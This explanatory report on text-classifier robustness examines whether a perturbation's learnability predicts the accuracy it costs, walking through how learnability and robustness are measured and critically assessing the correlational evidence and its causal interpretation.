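# Does the ease of learning a perturbation predict a classifier's vulnerability to it? Evidence and the requirements of a causal claim

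## Perturbations, shortcuts and the claim that connects them

A text classifier is a computer model that sorts texts into fixed categories, or labels, such as spam and not spam. Developers train it on texts whose labels they already know, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers mostly match those labels. A binary classifier has only two labels. Film reviews are a common example, and SST-2, a dataset widely used since 2013, consists of English film-review text labelled positive or negative.

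A review classifier can get more than 90% of clean reviews right and still fail on reviews that a person would find just as clear, because someone has mistyped a few letters or replaced vowels with digits. Some of these changes barely affect a model's accuracy, while others reduce it almost to chance. One proposed explanation is that the changes a model most easily learns to recognise do the most damage. A correlation fits this explanation, but whether ease of recognition causes the damage is a harder question, and asking it properly requires some definitions.

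### Three spellings of one review

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Clean | The film is a quiet delight from start to finish. |
| Typing errors | The fikm is a quiet deligjt from start to finidh. |
| Digits for letters | 7h3 f1lm 15 4 qu137 d3l1gh7 fr0m 574r7 70 f1n15h. |

The correct label is positive in every row. A perturbation is a rule that alters an input while leaving its correct label unchanged, and the lower two rows show two such rules at work. Dhole, Gangal and colleagues (2021), in *NL-Augmenter*, collected 117 rules for altering text, among them both of these. Their typing-error rule picks a few letters at random and replaces each with a neighbour on the keyboard. The digit spelling goes by the name of leet, after a habit of early internet users. (Some rules in the collection, such as swapping adjectives for their antonyms, can reverse the meaning of a review, and so are not perturbations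 in the present sense.)

People can read the altered versions with a little effort. Most classifiers, however, split text into subwords, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary. Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Clean Accuracy* that a typo can break a familiar word into unfamiliar chunks. For example, "delight" may be a single chunk that appeared thousands of times in positive training text, while "D3l1gh7" is likely to be split into several chunks that rarely appeared there.

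Robustness puts a number on the damage:

robustness = accuracy on perturbed test inputs − accuracy on clean test inputs,

for a model trained only on clean data. Suppose a classifier labels 92 of 100 clean reviews correctly, 88 of the same reviews with typing errors, and 61 of them in leet. Its robustness is −4 percentage points to typing errors and −31 to leet. The figure is usually negative, and lower is worse; fragility, or vulnerability, means low robustness to a given perturbation. A robustness of zero is no certificate of quality, since a model that guesses at random does equally badly on both sets.

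Measured drops can be larger than the invented ones. Dhole and colleagues tested a version of the language model RoBERTa trained on SST-2 by replacing characters with similar-looking ones, such as v for y. Accuracy fell from 94% to 56%, a robustness of −38 points on a task where guessing yields about 50%. The same replacements lowered accuracy by 23 points in a model that detects duplicate questions and by 44 points in a larger RoBERTa that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Changes to whole words lowered the larger model's accuracy by only 4.4 points on average.

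Current models lose less performance, but some perturbations still harm them more than others. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), 28 reasonably accurate models sorted users' requests by purpose. Typos did the most harm, random swaps of adjacent words lowered scores by 2.2 points on average, and putting everything in lower case did no measurable harm. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a test of six models on French text, keyboard typos again caused the largest losses at the highest intensity tested, between 0.89 and 4.02 points depending on the model. The harm also depends on the task. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), accuracy held up fairly well when models judged whether one sentence follows from another, but dropped much further on problems that need several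 steps of reasoning.

Fragility is therefore a property of a model–perturbation pair on a given task. It also cannot be inferred from a model's clean accuracy. In the 2026 intent study, Qwen2-7B-Instruct was the most accurate model on clean requests, but it lost nearly nine times as much accuracy to typos as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did.

### How a perturbation can become a shortcut

Leet spelling can also be a label cue, which is any feature of an input that predicts the label in a given training set, whether or not it bears on the task. If the positive reviews in a training set come from a forum whose members write in leet, and the negative reviews come from a newspaper, digits inside words predict the label. The word "delight" is also a label cue, but it has something to do with liking a film.

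A model trained on this set could score almost perfectly by detecting digits, but it would then misclassify a forum member's negative review. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more demanding conditions. In this report, a shortcut is the cue that such a rule relies on, which predicts the label in the training data but fails where the accidental association is absent.

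So leet is a shortcut only relative to some training set. A clean training set contains no leet, so leet cannot be a cue to anything there. Shortcut learning concerns how a model behaves after leet has coincided with a label during training, while robustness concerns how it responds to leet without that coincidence. It is not at all clear that the two should be related.

### The claim

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, asked why language models are less robust to some perturbations than to others. They proposed that the more learnable a perturbation is for a model, the less robust the model is to it. Learnability here means how well a model learns to identify a perturbation from a small amount of evidence. They estimated it by training models on random labels, with the perturbation marking one of the labels. They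 tested the claim on four models and eight perturbations, and reported the expected correlation on each of three datasets.

The claim can be read as comparing models or comparing perturbations. Taken literally, it compares models, so of two classifiers faced with leet, the one that learns leet faster should lose more accuracy to it. But the question that prompted the claim was why leet harms a given classifier more than typing errors do, which compares perturbations. One comparison can hold without the other. Every model might learn leet faster than typing errors and lose more accuracy to leet than to typing errors, even though the models that learn leet fastest lose the least to it. A correlation over all model–perturbation pairs mixes the two comparisons.

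Zhang and colleagues point out that the claim is not true by definition. Learnability and robustness are measured on separate models, which may share a design and a starting point but learn different things. To measure learnability, the experimenter trains a model on data that contain the perturbation, with labels that carry no information about sentiment, so the only useful thing the model can learn is to detect the perturbation. To measure robustness, the experimenter trains a model to separate positive reviews from negative ones on data without the perturbation, and introduces the perturbation only at the test.

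(The phrase "never saw it" needs a little care. Most modern classifiers begin as general language models, which developers pretrain on huge bodies of text before training them on the task, and that text may well contain typos of its own. The robustness model has not met the perturbation in its training for the task. It may have met something like it before.)

Two constructed cases show that how easily a model learns to detect a perturbation is logically independent of how much the perturbation harms a classifier. Suppose one perturbation appends the meaningless string "zqx" to every review. A model could learn to detect it from a handful of examples, and a sentiment classifier might still perform as well as before. Suppose another replaces each word of praise or blame with a rare synonym, a different one each time. A classifier that does not know the rare words would do badly, but the altered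 reviews would share no common mark that a model could learn to detect. Both cases are logically possible, so the claim could have turned out false, and experiments are needed to find out how far it is true.

### Why it might hold, and why it might not

In their slides on the paper, Zhang and colleagues explain the intuition for the claim that a model more sensitive to a perturbation is more likely to use it for prediction, and so can learn to identify it from little data. If sensitivity also makes the model's answers unstable when the perturbation appears unexpectedly, then learnability and vulnerability should rise together.

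A toy example shows what the claim requires. A trained network represents a review as a list of numbers *h* and computes a sentiment score *w·h*, a weighted sum of those numbers. A score above zero means positive. A perturbation moves *h* to *h + d*, which changes the score by *w·d*. How easily a new classifier could pick out the perturbed reviews depends roughly on how large and consistent the shift *d* is, but the change in score also depends on the weights *w*. If the weights bear no special relation to the shift, larger shifts will on average change the score more, and the claim holds as a tendency.

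But the weights may cancel out the shift. If *h* = (2, 0) and *w* = (1, 0), the score is 2 and the second number has no effect on it. A perturbation with *d* = (−3, 4) lowers the score to −1 and flips the label. One with *d* = (0, 5) is just as large but leaves the score at 2. This illustrates the intuition against the claim, which is that a model can detect a change without changing its prediction, much as a person notices at once that a letter is all in capitals but understands it no differently. The calculation is a considerable simplification, since measuring learnability involves training the network itself, which can change *h* as well as *w*. In the claim's favor, though, clean training data contain no leet, so nothing in the training pushes the weights towards values that cancel it out. If the model does ignore leet, the cause is either chance or pretraining.

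Zhang and colleagues found that when every training example with the marked label carried the perturbation, all of their models learned to identify all of the perturbations, including the mild ones. Whether a model can learn to identify a perturbation therefore cannot explain why some perturbations are damaging and others are harmless. If anything about learning explains the difference, it is how little evidence a model needs to learn the perturbation.

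### Predicting, explaining and intervening

People who say that learnability "accounts for" fragility may mean any of three things, and the evidence for them differs.

The claim may be that learnability *predicts* fragility, meaning that knowing how learnable a perturbation is for a model helps forecast the loss of accuracy. A correlation is enough for this, whatever its cause, provided that it holds for new pairs of model and perturbation. Such forecasts have modest practical value, so the claim must be interesting for some other reason. Measuring robustness takes one trained classifier and a perturbed test set, whereas measuring learnability takes additional training runs, so anyone who only wants to know the loss would do better to measure it directly.

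They may be making the stronger claim that learnability *explains* fragility, meaning that a perturbation does damage partly because the model learns it easily. Shmueli (2011), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, argues that researchers commonly conflate explanation with prediction and that many disciplines assume a model good at one must be good at the other. The two are easy to confuse because statisticians also use "explain" for the share of variation that a correlation captures, which does not imply causation. Zhang and colleagues describe their result as an "empirical explanation", which can be read either way.

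The claim may also mean that *lowering* learnability would reduce fragility. Whether that is true can depend on how learnability is lowered. For example, a perfect spelling corrector applied before a classifier in both training and testing would stop typing errors from reaching the model, so it could not learn to identify them and they could not harm it. The corrector would eliminate both learnability and fragility, but the loss of learnability would not be what eliminated the fragility. Conversely, learnability might be part of the mechanism, yet every available way of lowering it might make the model worse at its task. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established causation, but they suggest that lowering learnability may improve robustness, which a correlation alone cannot establish.

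### The vocabulary of cause and effect

The question of whether eating breakfast affects body weight can illustrate the remaining terms. Eating breakfast is the treatment, or supposed cause, and body weight is the outcome. *Association between Breakfast Skipping and Body Weight*, a review of studies that followed people without interfering in their habits, links skipping breakfast to becoming overweight, but the studies are few and differ considerably. The review also calls for more attention to confounders, which are variables that influence both the treatment and the outcome and so can create a correlation between them. For example, night work might lead people to miss breakfast and also to sleep badly and gain weight, in which case eating breakfast would predict weight even if it had no effect on it.

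Gardos (2026), in *Causal Inference I recap*, a set of university course slides, puts the difference as one between seeing and doing. Seeing asks how weight *Y* is distributed among people who happen to eat breakfast, written *P(Y | X = 1)*. Doing asks how it would be distributed if someone made everybody eat breakfast, written *P(Y | do(X = 1))*. Where there is confounding, the two differ. The average treatment effect is the mean difference in outcome between treating and not treating the same units:

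average treatment effect = E[*Y* | do(*X* = 1)] − E[*Y* | do(*X* = 0)],

where E stands for the mean. Nobody can observe one person both eating and skipping breakfast over the same weeks, and a randomised trial gets round this by letting chance decide who does which. Night workers then fall into both groups in similar proportions, as do people with any other trait, measured or not, and the difference between the groups' mean outcomes estimates the effect.

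Bohan Brown, Milanes and colleagues (2021), in *Eating versus skipping breakfast has no discernible effect on obesity-related anthropometric outcomes*, pooled ten such trials. The breakfast groups ended up 0.17 kg heavier relative to the skippers, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.40 kg lighter to 0.73 kg heavier. This is compatible with no effect and, if anything, points the opposite way from the observational studies. The trials lasted between six days and 16 weeks, so they could have missed a slow effect. The average can also hide effects that cancel out, and one subgroup result gave some sign that people did better when assigned to the habit they already had.

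For classifiers, the unit is a model–perturbation pair, the treatment is learnability and the outcome is robustness. Like night work in the breakfast example, the way a perturbation changes the splitting of text could affect both treatment and outcome. A perturbation that breaks words into unfamiliar subwords could be easy to recognise and also leave the classifier with little information to use. Zhang and colleagues observe that leet and look-alike letters, which were highly learnable, strongly affect how a model splits up text. An experimenter cannot randomly assign a degree of learnability to a pair, as they could assign a person to skip breakfast. They have to alter the perturbation, the training data or the model, and each of those changes may affect robustness other than through learnability.

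## How the ease of learning a perturbation is measured

Experimenters cannot set how learnable a perturbation is for a given model, but they can measure it. Models learn even mild perturbations when given many examples, so the measure has to capture how few examples a model needs. *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations* therefore limits the number of perturbed examples and mixes them into a dataset that contains nothing else to learn.

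### The procedure

Take leet spelling and a set of film reviews.

1. Discard the sentiment labels and give each training review a new label, 0 or 1, by tossing a coin.
2. Rewrite each review labelled 1 in leet with probability *p*. Leave the reviews labelled 0 alone.
3. Train the model to predict the new labels.
4. Give the test reviews random labels too, and keep those labelled 1. Record the model's accuracy on them as they stand, then rewrite all of them in leet and record its accuracy again.
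5. Subtract the first accuracy from the second.

For a given model and perturbation, then,

learnability at *p* = *A\**(*p*) − *A*(*p*),

where *A\** is the accuracy on the perturbed test reviews labelled 1 and *A* is the accuracy on the same reviews when clean. Suppose the test set has 12,500 reviews labelled 1. The trained model answers 1 for 11,500 of them in leet (92%) and for 1,500 of them in ordinary spelling (12%). Its learnability at that *p* is 0.92 − 0.12 = 0.80.

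The formula resembles the one for robustness, where a large negative difference means damage. In this formula, a large positive difference means that the model has learned the cue.

The coin tosses are essential. If the experimenter kept the sentiment labels and rewrote only positive reviews, the model could succeed by relying on words such as "delight", and its accuracy would reveal little about leet. (What else the randomisation allows one to infer is a matter for causal theory.)

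### From eight scores to one number

Zhang and colleagues ran the procedure at eight values of *p* between 0.001 and 1. The smaller values mean very few perturbed examples. Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, usually called IMDB, is one of the three datasets in the study and has 25,000 training reviews and 25,000 test reviews. If an experimenter uses the whole training set, about 12,500 reviews receive the label 1, and a fraction *p* of those are in leet. The last column below shows invented results for one pair.

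| *p* | Leet reviews among 25,000, on average | Learnability (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 62.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 125 | 0.4 |
| 0.02 | 250 | 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 625 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1,250 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 6,250 | 1 |
| 1 | 12,500 | 1 |

Average learnability is the area under the curve that joins these points, with *p* on a logarithmic scale. Between two neighbouring values of *p*, the area is the mean of the two scores times the distance between the logarithms:

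½ (*L*₁ + *L*₂) × (log *p*₂ − log *p*₁).

With base-10 logarithms, the step from 0.001 to 0.005 contributes 0.05 × 0.699 = 0.035. The next three steps contribute 0.075, 0.181 and 0.358, and the flat stretch from 0.05 to 1 contributes 1.301, for a total of 1.95. A model that scored 1 at every *p* would get 3, because the scale from 0.001 to 1 covers three factors of ten.

Zhang and colleagues' slides summarising the method do not state the base of the logarithm, but the published averages fit base 10. Using natural logarithms would multiply every average by about 2.3, making the example 4.49 out of 6.91. The base does not affect the ranking of pairs or any correlation.

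The logarithmic scale makes differences in learnability easier to see. Suppose a second perturbation takes longer to learn, with scores of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.8, 1, 1 and 1. Its average learnability is 1.60, compared with 1.95 for the first. On a linear scale, the two areas would be almost equal, at 0.966 and 0.984 out of a possible 0.999, because values of *p* above 0.1 would take up nine tenths of the axis and both models have finished learning by then.

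Despite its name, average learnability is an area, which must be divided by 3 to give an average score (0.65 in the example). The area can also indicate how little evidence the model needs. If learnability jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold *p*₀, the area is −log₁₀ *p*₀, so each extra point means that the model needs a tenth as many examples. An area of 1.95 corresponds to a jump at *p* = 0.011, or about 140 leet reviews in IMDB. This interpretation works only if the curve rises from 0 to 1, which it may not.

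Average learnability also depends on the size of the dataset, because *p* is a share, not a count. In a set of 2,500 reviews, *p* = 0.001 would mean one or two reviews in leet. If only the number of leet reviews mattered, cutting the dataset to a tenth would move the curve in the example to the right and lower its average from 1.95 to about 0.9, even with the same model design and perturbation. Averages from datasets of different sizes are therefore not comparable, and correlations have to be computed within one dataset. Chance also adds some noise when *p* is small. If each review in the full dataset is converted independently with probability 0.001, the number of leet reviews will usually be between 6 and 19.

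### What the score mixes together

Ideally the score would depend only on how well the model has learned to recognise the perturbation. It also depends on what the model does with clean text, as one can derive from the definition. (The argument that follows is such a derivation, not an experimental finding.)

In the test set, label 1 means only that a coin came up a certain way, and a clean review labelled 1 is just a clean review. The accuracy on these reviews is therefore the share of clean reviews for which the model answers 1, and the same goes for the perturbed ones. So

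learnability at *p* = P(model answers 1 | perturbed) − P(model answers 1 | clean).

The first term is what one wants to know. The second depends on what the model learned about clean text, on which the training data give very little guidance. Out of *N* training reviews, *N*/2 have the label 0, and all of these are clean. Another *N*/2 have the label 1, of which a share 1 − *p* is clean. Among clean training reviews, the share labelled 1 is therefore

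(1 − *p*) / (2 − *p*).

At *p* = 0.02 this is 0.495. An ideal learner, which always gives the more likely answer, would answer 0 for every clean review and 1 for every perturbed one. It would score 1 at every *p* above 0, and its average learnability would be the maximum of 3.

But an ideal learner acts on the difference between 49.5% and 50.5%, which a real model may well miss. Suppose a model has learned perfectly that leet means label 1, and guesses at random on clean text. It predicts 1 for all the leet reviews and half of the clean ones, so it scores 0.5. Another model might detect leet in only half of the leet reviews and predict 0 for everything else. It also scores 0.5, although it has learned the cue far less well.

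The average can even be lower for a model that learns the perturbation from fewer examples. For example, a model might master leet from a dozen examples but guess on clean text for every *p* up to 0.1. By *p* = 0.5 only a third of the clean training reviews have the label 1, so from there on the model might label every clean review 0. Its scores would then be 0.5 at the first six values of *p* and 1 at the last two, which gives an average learnability of 1.83. The model in the table above got 1.95, although it had learned nothing from a dozen examples and needed several hundred to master the cue.

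Chance imbalance in the labels can also affect a model that learns which label is more common among clean reviews. If each label is assigned by a separate coin toss, the labels will not split exactly in half, and at small *p* this imbalance can outweigh the one the procedure creates. With 25,000 reviews, label 1 will be more common among clean reviews in about 47% of runs at *p* = 0.001, 21% at *p* = 0.01 and 6% at *p* = 0.02. In such a run, a model that has fully learned leet and gives every clean review the more common label will predict 1 for every review and score 0. Assigning exactly equal numbers of each label would prevent this.

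Chance can also produce a nonzero score when the model has learned nothing about the perturbation. When *p* = 0, no training review is in leet, but leet may still push the model's internal representation far from anything in training, and the model may happen to label nearly all leet inputs 1, or nearly all 0. The score would then be about +0.5 or −0.5. Because the two labels are interchangeable when *p* = 0, these chance scores cancel out over many runs, but they may not over one or two. They are also likely to be largest for the perturbations that disrupt a model most, which is a problem because the measure is supposed to be independent of disruption.

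This problem probably does less to weaken the claim that learnable perturbations are damaging when the evidence compares perturbations within one model, because the model's habits on clean text will be similar whichever perturbation the experimenter uses. It matters more when the evidence compares models. One model may guess on clean text where another settles on a single answer, and that difference would affect their learnability scores even though it has nothing to do with leet. Experimenters could resolve this by publishing the two accuracies separately, which requires no additional training runs.

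### Two variants and the cost of the measurement

A classifier normally computes a probability for each label and then picks the more likely one. The probability-based variant of learnability uses the probabilities directly. It is the mean probability that the model gives to label 1 on perturbed test reviews minus the mean on clean ones. This reduces the problem with clean text, because a shift in the probability of label 1 from 0.49 to 0.51 flips the model's answer but barely changes the mean.

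Using probabilities also changes the scale. A model that has learned the cue and whose probabilities match the frequencies in the training data would give label 1 a probability of 1 on leet and (1 − *p*)/(2 − *p*) on clean text. The difference is 1/(2 − *p*), which is barely above 0.5 at small *p* and reaches 1 only at *p* = 1. Over the eight values of *p*, such a model gets an average of about 1.7, while the ideal learner got 3 on the accuracy-based version. A probability-based score of 0.5 at *p* = 0.02 is therefore about the highest a well-calibrated model can get, while an accuracy-based score of 0.5 could mean several things. An overconfident model can exceed these values, so the probability-based score also partly reflects confidence.

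The other variant uses a single value of *p* instead of the area, which requires fewer training runs. Each value of *p* needs a new training set, and so a new model. With four models, eight perturbations and eight values of *p*, a full set of curves takes 256 training runs on each dataset, not counting repeats to average out chance. A single *p* takes 32, and measuring robustness for the same 32 pairs takes four training runs.

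If only one value of *p* is used, it must be one at which the scores distinguish the pairs. At *p* = 1 every pair scores close to 1, and at *p* = 0.001 many may score close to 0. In the two invented examples above, the scores differ by 0.4 at *p* = 0.02 and not at all at *p* = 0.1. The best value will depend on the size of the dataset and on the models, and an experimenter who tries several values and keeps the one whose scores correlate best with robustness will overstate the correlation.

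### Which perturbations the procedure can handle

The score is informative about a model only if perturbed text can be distinguished from clean text. If a perturbation replaced each first name in a review with another common first name, no model could learn to detect the change from the text alone, because "Anna steals every scene" is as ordinary a sentence as "Maria steals every scene". Learnability would be close to zero for every model.

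The perturbation must also be absent from the original data. Suppose a share *q* of the original reviews already has the mark that the perturbation leaves. These reviews are spread evenly over the two random labels, so the mark turns up under label 0 as well. Among all training reviews with the mark, the share labelled 1 is

(*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*) / (2*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*).

If *q* = 0, this is 1, and the mark is a perfect cue for label 1. If *q* = 0.3, it is only 0.51 when *p* = 0.02, and 0.77 even when *p* = 1. Ignoring such an unreliable cue would be sensible, so a model's low score would not show that the mark was hard for it to recognise.

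Doubled punctuation, which turns "Great!" into "Great!!", already occurs in Yelp reviews, so Zhang and colleagues dropped it from their Yelp experiments. They kept it for the other datasets, where it and changes to white space were among the least learnable perturbations. In their slides, they suggest that both changes have weaker effects on how a model splits text into subwords, and that similar noise may already occur in the pretraining text. Filtering the task data cannot remove familiarity gained in pretraining. But if pretraining has made a model insensitive to doubled punctuation, the perturbation's low learnability is a property of that model, not a flaw in the measurement.

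### Description length, another measure of ease

Researchers who study what language models represent have a different way of measuring how little evidence a model needs. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) treat it as a communication problem. Alice and Bob have the same texts, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. They agree beforehand on a model, its random starting point and a training method.

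Alice sends the first few labels without compression, at one bit each if there are two possible labels. She and Bob then train identical models on those labels. From here on Alice can use the model's predictions to compress what she sends, so that a label to which the model gives probability *r* costs −log₂ *r* bits. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. After each block of labels, both of them retrain on everything sent so far. If there are *K* possible labels, *t*₁ labels in the first block and *S* blocks in all, the total is

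codelength = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ P*ᵢ*(labels in block *i* + 1 | texts),

where P*ᵢ* is the model trained on the first *i* blocks and the sum runs from 1 to *S* − 1. The scheme is an online or prequential code.

Suppose there are 1,000 texts, half of them in leet, and each text's label records whether it is in leet. Alice sends the first 10 labels in 10 bits. If a model trained on those 10 gives each correct label in the next 90 a probability of 0.7, those 90 labels take 46 bits. If a model trained on all 100 then gives each remaining correct label a probability of 0.99, the last 900 take 13 bits. The total is 69 bits, compared with 1,000 without any learning. For a subtler perturbation, the two probabilities might be 0.5 and 0.7, and the total would be 563 bits, a longer code because the perturbation is harder to learn.

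Voita and Titov wanted a better measure than the accuracy of a probe, which is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal representation. They compared a real task, tagging each word with its part of speech, with a control task in which every word in the vocabulary has a randomly chosen tag. At the lowest layer of the language model ELMo, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). Codelength ordered the tasks more sensibly, with 302,000 bits for the random tags and 173,000 for the real ones, because the probe needed far more data to memorise the random tags. At this layer, accuracy gave the wrong order for eight of ten probe designs, while codelength gave the right order for all ten. Average learnability is preferable to accuracy at *p* = 1 for the same reason, since accuracy at that point does not distinguish slow learners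 from fast ones.

There are good reasons to treat the length of the code as a measure of what the model had to learn. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) splits the total into the bits that the final model would have needed anyway and the excess used before it converged, and takes the excess as the final model's description length. On this view, a model is simple if it can be learned from few samples. Researchers had long argued informally that the online code must contain a description of the trained network. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves a version of this, in which the excess is an upper bound on the description length of the network's parameters. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) recommends the method for pretrained networks that are trained further, because it doesn't rely on counting parameters, which is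 a poor guide to complexity in those networks.

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, applied description length to cues in a training set, and their version is the closest to learnability. A probe usually leaves the language model unchanged, but they trained the whole network to tell texts with a feature from texts without it, as Zhang and colleagues do with perturbations. For 200,000 artificial sequences of numbers, detecting whether a sequence contained the number 2 took about 400 bits, whereas detecting whether its first and last numbers matched took about 398,000. Sending the labels without a model would have taken only 200,000. Lovering and colleagues explain that classifiers trained on the small early blocks overfitted and so predicted worse than an even guess. A very long code can therefore reflect early overfitting as well as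 the difficulty of the feature.

Description length is measured by increasing the amount of data, with labels that the feature predicts perfectly. Average learnability is instead measured by increasing the share of a fixed amount of data that carries the cue, and most of the labels are random. A model that quickly learns a clear pattern from a small dataset might still be slow to learn a rare one among thousands of random labels, especially if it can memorise those labels individually. The setup for average learnability is arguably closer to a real training set, in which an accidental cue may appear in a small fraction of the texts.

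Codelength would be a poor measure on the random labels themselves. At *p* = 0.02, even an ideal learner would need about 24,750 bits to send the 25,000 labels, because the label of each clean review takes almost one bit however good the model is. Learning everything about leet would save only about 250 bits. More generally, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* that description length grows without limit as the dataset grows if the labels are partly unpredictable.

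Whitney and colleagues also found that dataset size can reverse a ranking. They compared three layers of ELMo by how easily a probe could learn parts of speech from each. The lowest layer had the shortest code with 461 examples but the longest with 474,838. They propose two alternative measures, both of which require the experimenter to set a target error in advance. One, surplus description length, counts only the loss above that target. The other is the number of examples a model needs to reach it.

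Average learnability has a similar weakness, except that the result depends on the range of *p* instead of the size of the dataset. Suppose one pair scores 0.5 at every *p*, and another scores 0 until *p* reaches 0.03 and 1 from then on. Between 0.001 and 1, both have an average learnability of about 1.5. If the range started at 0.01, the second pair would have the higher average learnability, 1.5 against 1.0. If it started at 0.0001, the first would, 2.0 against 1.5. Following Whitney and colleagues' second proposal, one could instead report how many perturbed examples a model needs before it predicts 1 for, say, 90% of perturbed test reviews and for no more than 60% of clean ones. That number would not depend on where the range of *p* begins, as long as the range included it. A model whose predictions on clean text are random could still meet the criterion.

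## Correlational evidence from text classifiers

*Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations* finds a strong correlation between average learnability and robustness across four models and eight perturbations, on all three datasets. How strongly this supports the claim depends on the number of independent observations behind the correlation, and on whether it comes from differences between perturbations or between models.

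### What the study found

One of the four models, TextRNN, is a recurrent network, an older design that reads a text one word at a time. The other three, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, are pretrained transformers, which relate all the words of a text to one another. The eight perturbations were typing errors, leet, look-alike letters, random capitals, altered white space, doubled punctuation, abbreviations and shuffled words. Two of the datasets, IMDB and Yelp, contain reviews to classify as positive or negative. The third contains pairs of questions from Quora, and the task is to decide whether the two mean the same thing.

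The experimenters tested four models on eight perturbations, which gives 32 model–perturbation pairs, or 28 on Yelp, where they left out doubled punctuation. For each pair they measured average learnability, robustness, and the gain from data augmentation, which is how much accuracy on perturbed text improves when the training set also contains perturbed copies with their correct labels. They used three random seeds, which determine the random choices made in training. Extra seeds make each pair's scores less noisy but do not add pairs.

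A rank correlation compares two orderings of the same items. It is 1 if the orderings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If there are *n* items without ties, and *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks, then

rank correlation = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

| Dataset | Pairs | Learnability and robustness | Learnability and gain from augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
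| IMDB | 32 | −0.643 | 0.756 |
| Yelp | 28 | −0.821 | 0.846 |
| Quora question pairs | 32 | −0.695 | 0.750 |

The correlations are negative, so more learnable pairs tend to be less robust. If both quantities follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, a correlation of −0.643 means that, of two pairs picked at random, the more learnable one is also the less robust one about 73% of the time. For −0.821, the figure is about 81%. These are strong associations by the standards of most fields, but there are many exceptions.

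The agreement between datasets is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experiments on all three used the same models and nearly the same perturbations, and two of the datasets have the same task. Anything unusual about leet or BERT would affect all three correlations.

The use of the correlation also changed between versions of the paper. Zhang and colleagues used it to validate their metric in the October 2021 draft, but the version published in May 2022 presents it as a finding. One correlation can hardly serve both purposes. If learnability counts as a good measure because it tracks robustness, then the correlation is no longer a discovery about learnability. Judging a metric by a correlation also gives researchers a reason to tune the metric to raise it. There is no sign that this happened here, and testing the metric on a fresh set of perturbations would be the natural check.

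### Most of the signal comes from small values of *p*

On IMDB, the correlation with robustness is very different at different values of the perturbation probability *p*:

| *p* | Correlation of learnability at *p* with robustness |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.636 |
| 0.05 | −0.158 |
| 0.5 | +0.155 |
| 1 | +0.252 |

At *p* = 0.02, the correlation is almost as strong as for the average over all eight values. At 0.05 it is much weaker, and at the two largest values it has the opposite sign to the one predicted. None of these last three correlations is distinguishable from zero, even if all 32 pairs are independent. The 95% confidence interval for +0.252, for example, is about −0.11 to +0.55.

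This is probably because most models have finished learning by then. If every pair scores between 0.97 and 1, a rank correlation still uses only their order, so a difference of 0.001 counts as much as a difference of 0.3 would. The order then reflects chance, or the model's behavior on clean text, more than ease of learning.

This pattern fits the original claim, which defined learnability as learning from a small amount of evidence. It also means that the result depends on how learnability is measured. An average on a linear scale could easily have produced a weaker correlation, because small random differences near the ceiling would have had more weight. The correlation also drops from −0.636 to −0.158 between two neighbouring values of *p*.

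### How many independent observations are there?

Zhang and colleagues call the correlation statistically significant. The ordinary significance test assumes that the pairs are independent, but eight of the 32 pairs share BERT and four share leet. If leet happens to be both easy to learn and damaging, it will probably be so for several of the four models, and one coincidence will be counted up to four times. *Repeated Measures Correlation*, a methodological article, illustrates the general problem with the example of measuring the same people's height and weight at three different times. It notes that analysing such data as if they were independent is widespread and often leads to wrong results.

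A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The usual way to get a confidence interval for a correlation *r* is to convert it to

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)),

add and subtract 1.96/√(*n* − 3), and convert both ends back. For *r* = −0.643, *z* is −0.763. With 32 independent points the margin is 0.364, and with 8 it is 0.877. The second case corresponds to models that agree so closely about every perturbation that only the perturbations count as separate observations.

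| Dataset | Correlation | Interval if all pairs are independent | Interval if only perturbations are |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | −0.643 | −0.81 to −0.38 | −0.93 to +0.11 |
| Yelp | −0.821 | −0.91 to −0.65 | −0.97 to −0.18 |
| Quora question pairs | −0.695 | −0.84 to −0.46 | −0.94 to +0.02 |

In the cautious version, IMDB and Quora no longer exclude a correlation of zero, although Quora comes close. Yelp still does, with only seven points. (The method is approximate for ranks, and a common correction widens the Yelp interval to about −0.98 to −0.03. That still excludes zero, but barely.)

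The truth probably lies somewhere between these extremes. When two quantities are unrelated, 32 pairs arranged in this way are worth roughly

32 / (1 + 3*a* + 7*b*)

independent ones. To get *a*, take the share of the variation in learnability that is due to the perturbation, and multiply it by the same share for robustness. To get *b*, do the same with the shares due to the model. The 3 and the 7 are the numbers of other pairs that share a given pair's perturbation and its model. If the perturbation explains everything, the result is 8, and if the model explains everything, it is 4. Suppose that the perturbation accounts for half of the variation in each quantity and the model for a fifth. Then *a* is 0.25, *b* is 0.04, and the 32 pairs are worth about 16. The interval for IMDB would run from −0.86 to −0.22, which is wide but excludes zero.

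Related work has made corrections of this size. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) correlated several measurements across the layers of language models. They estimated that each correlation had an effective sample size of three to five, because neighbouring layers resemble one another, and listed this among the weaknesses of their argument.

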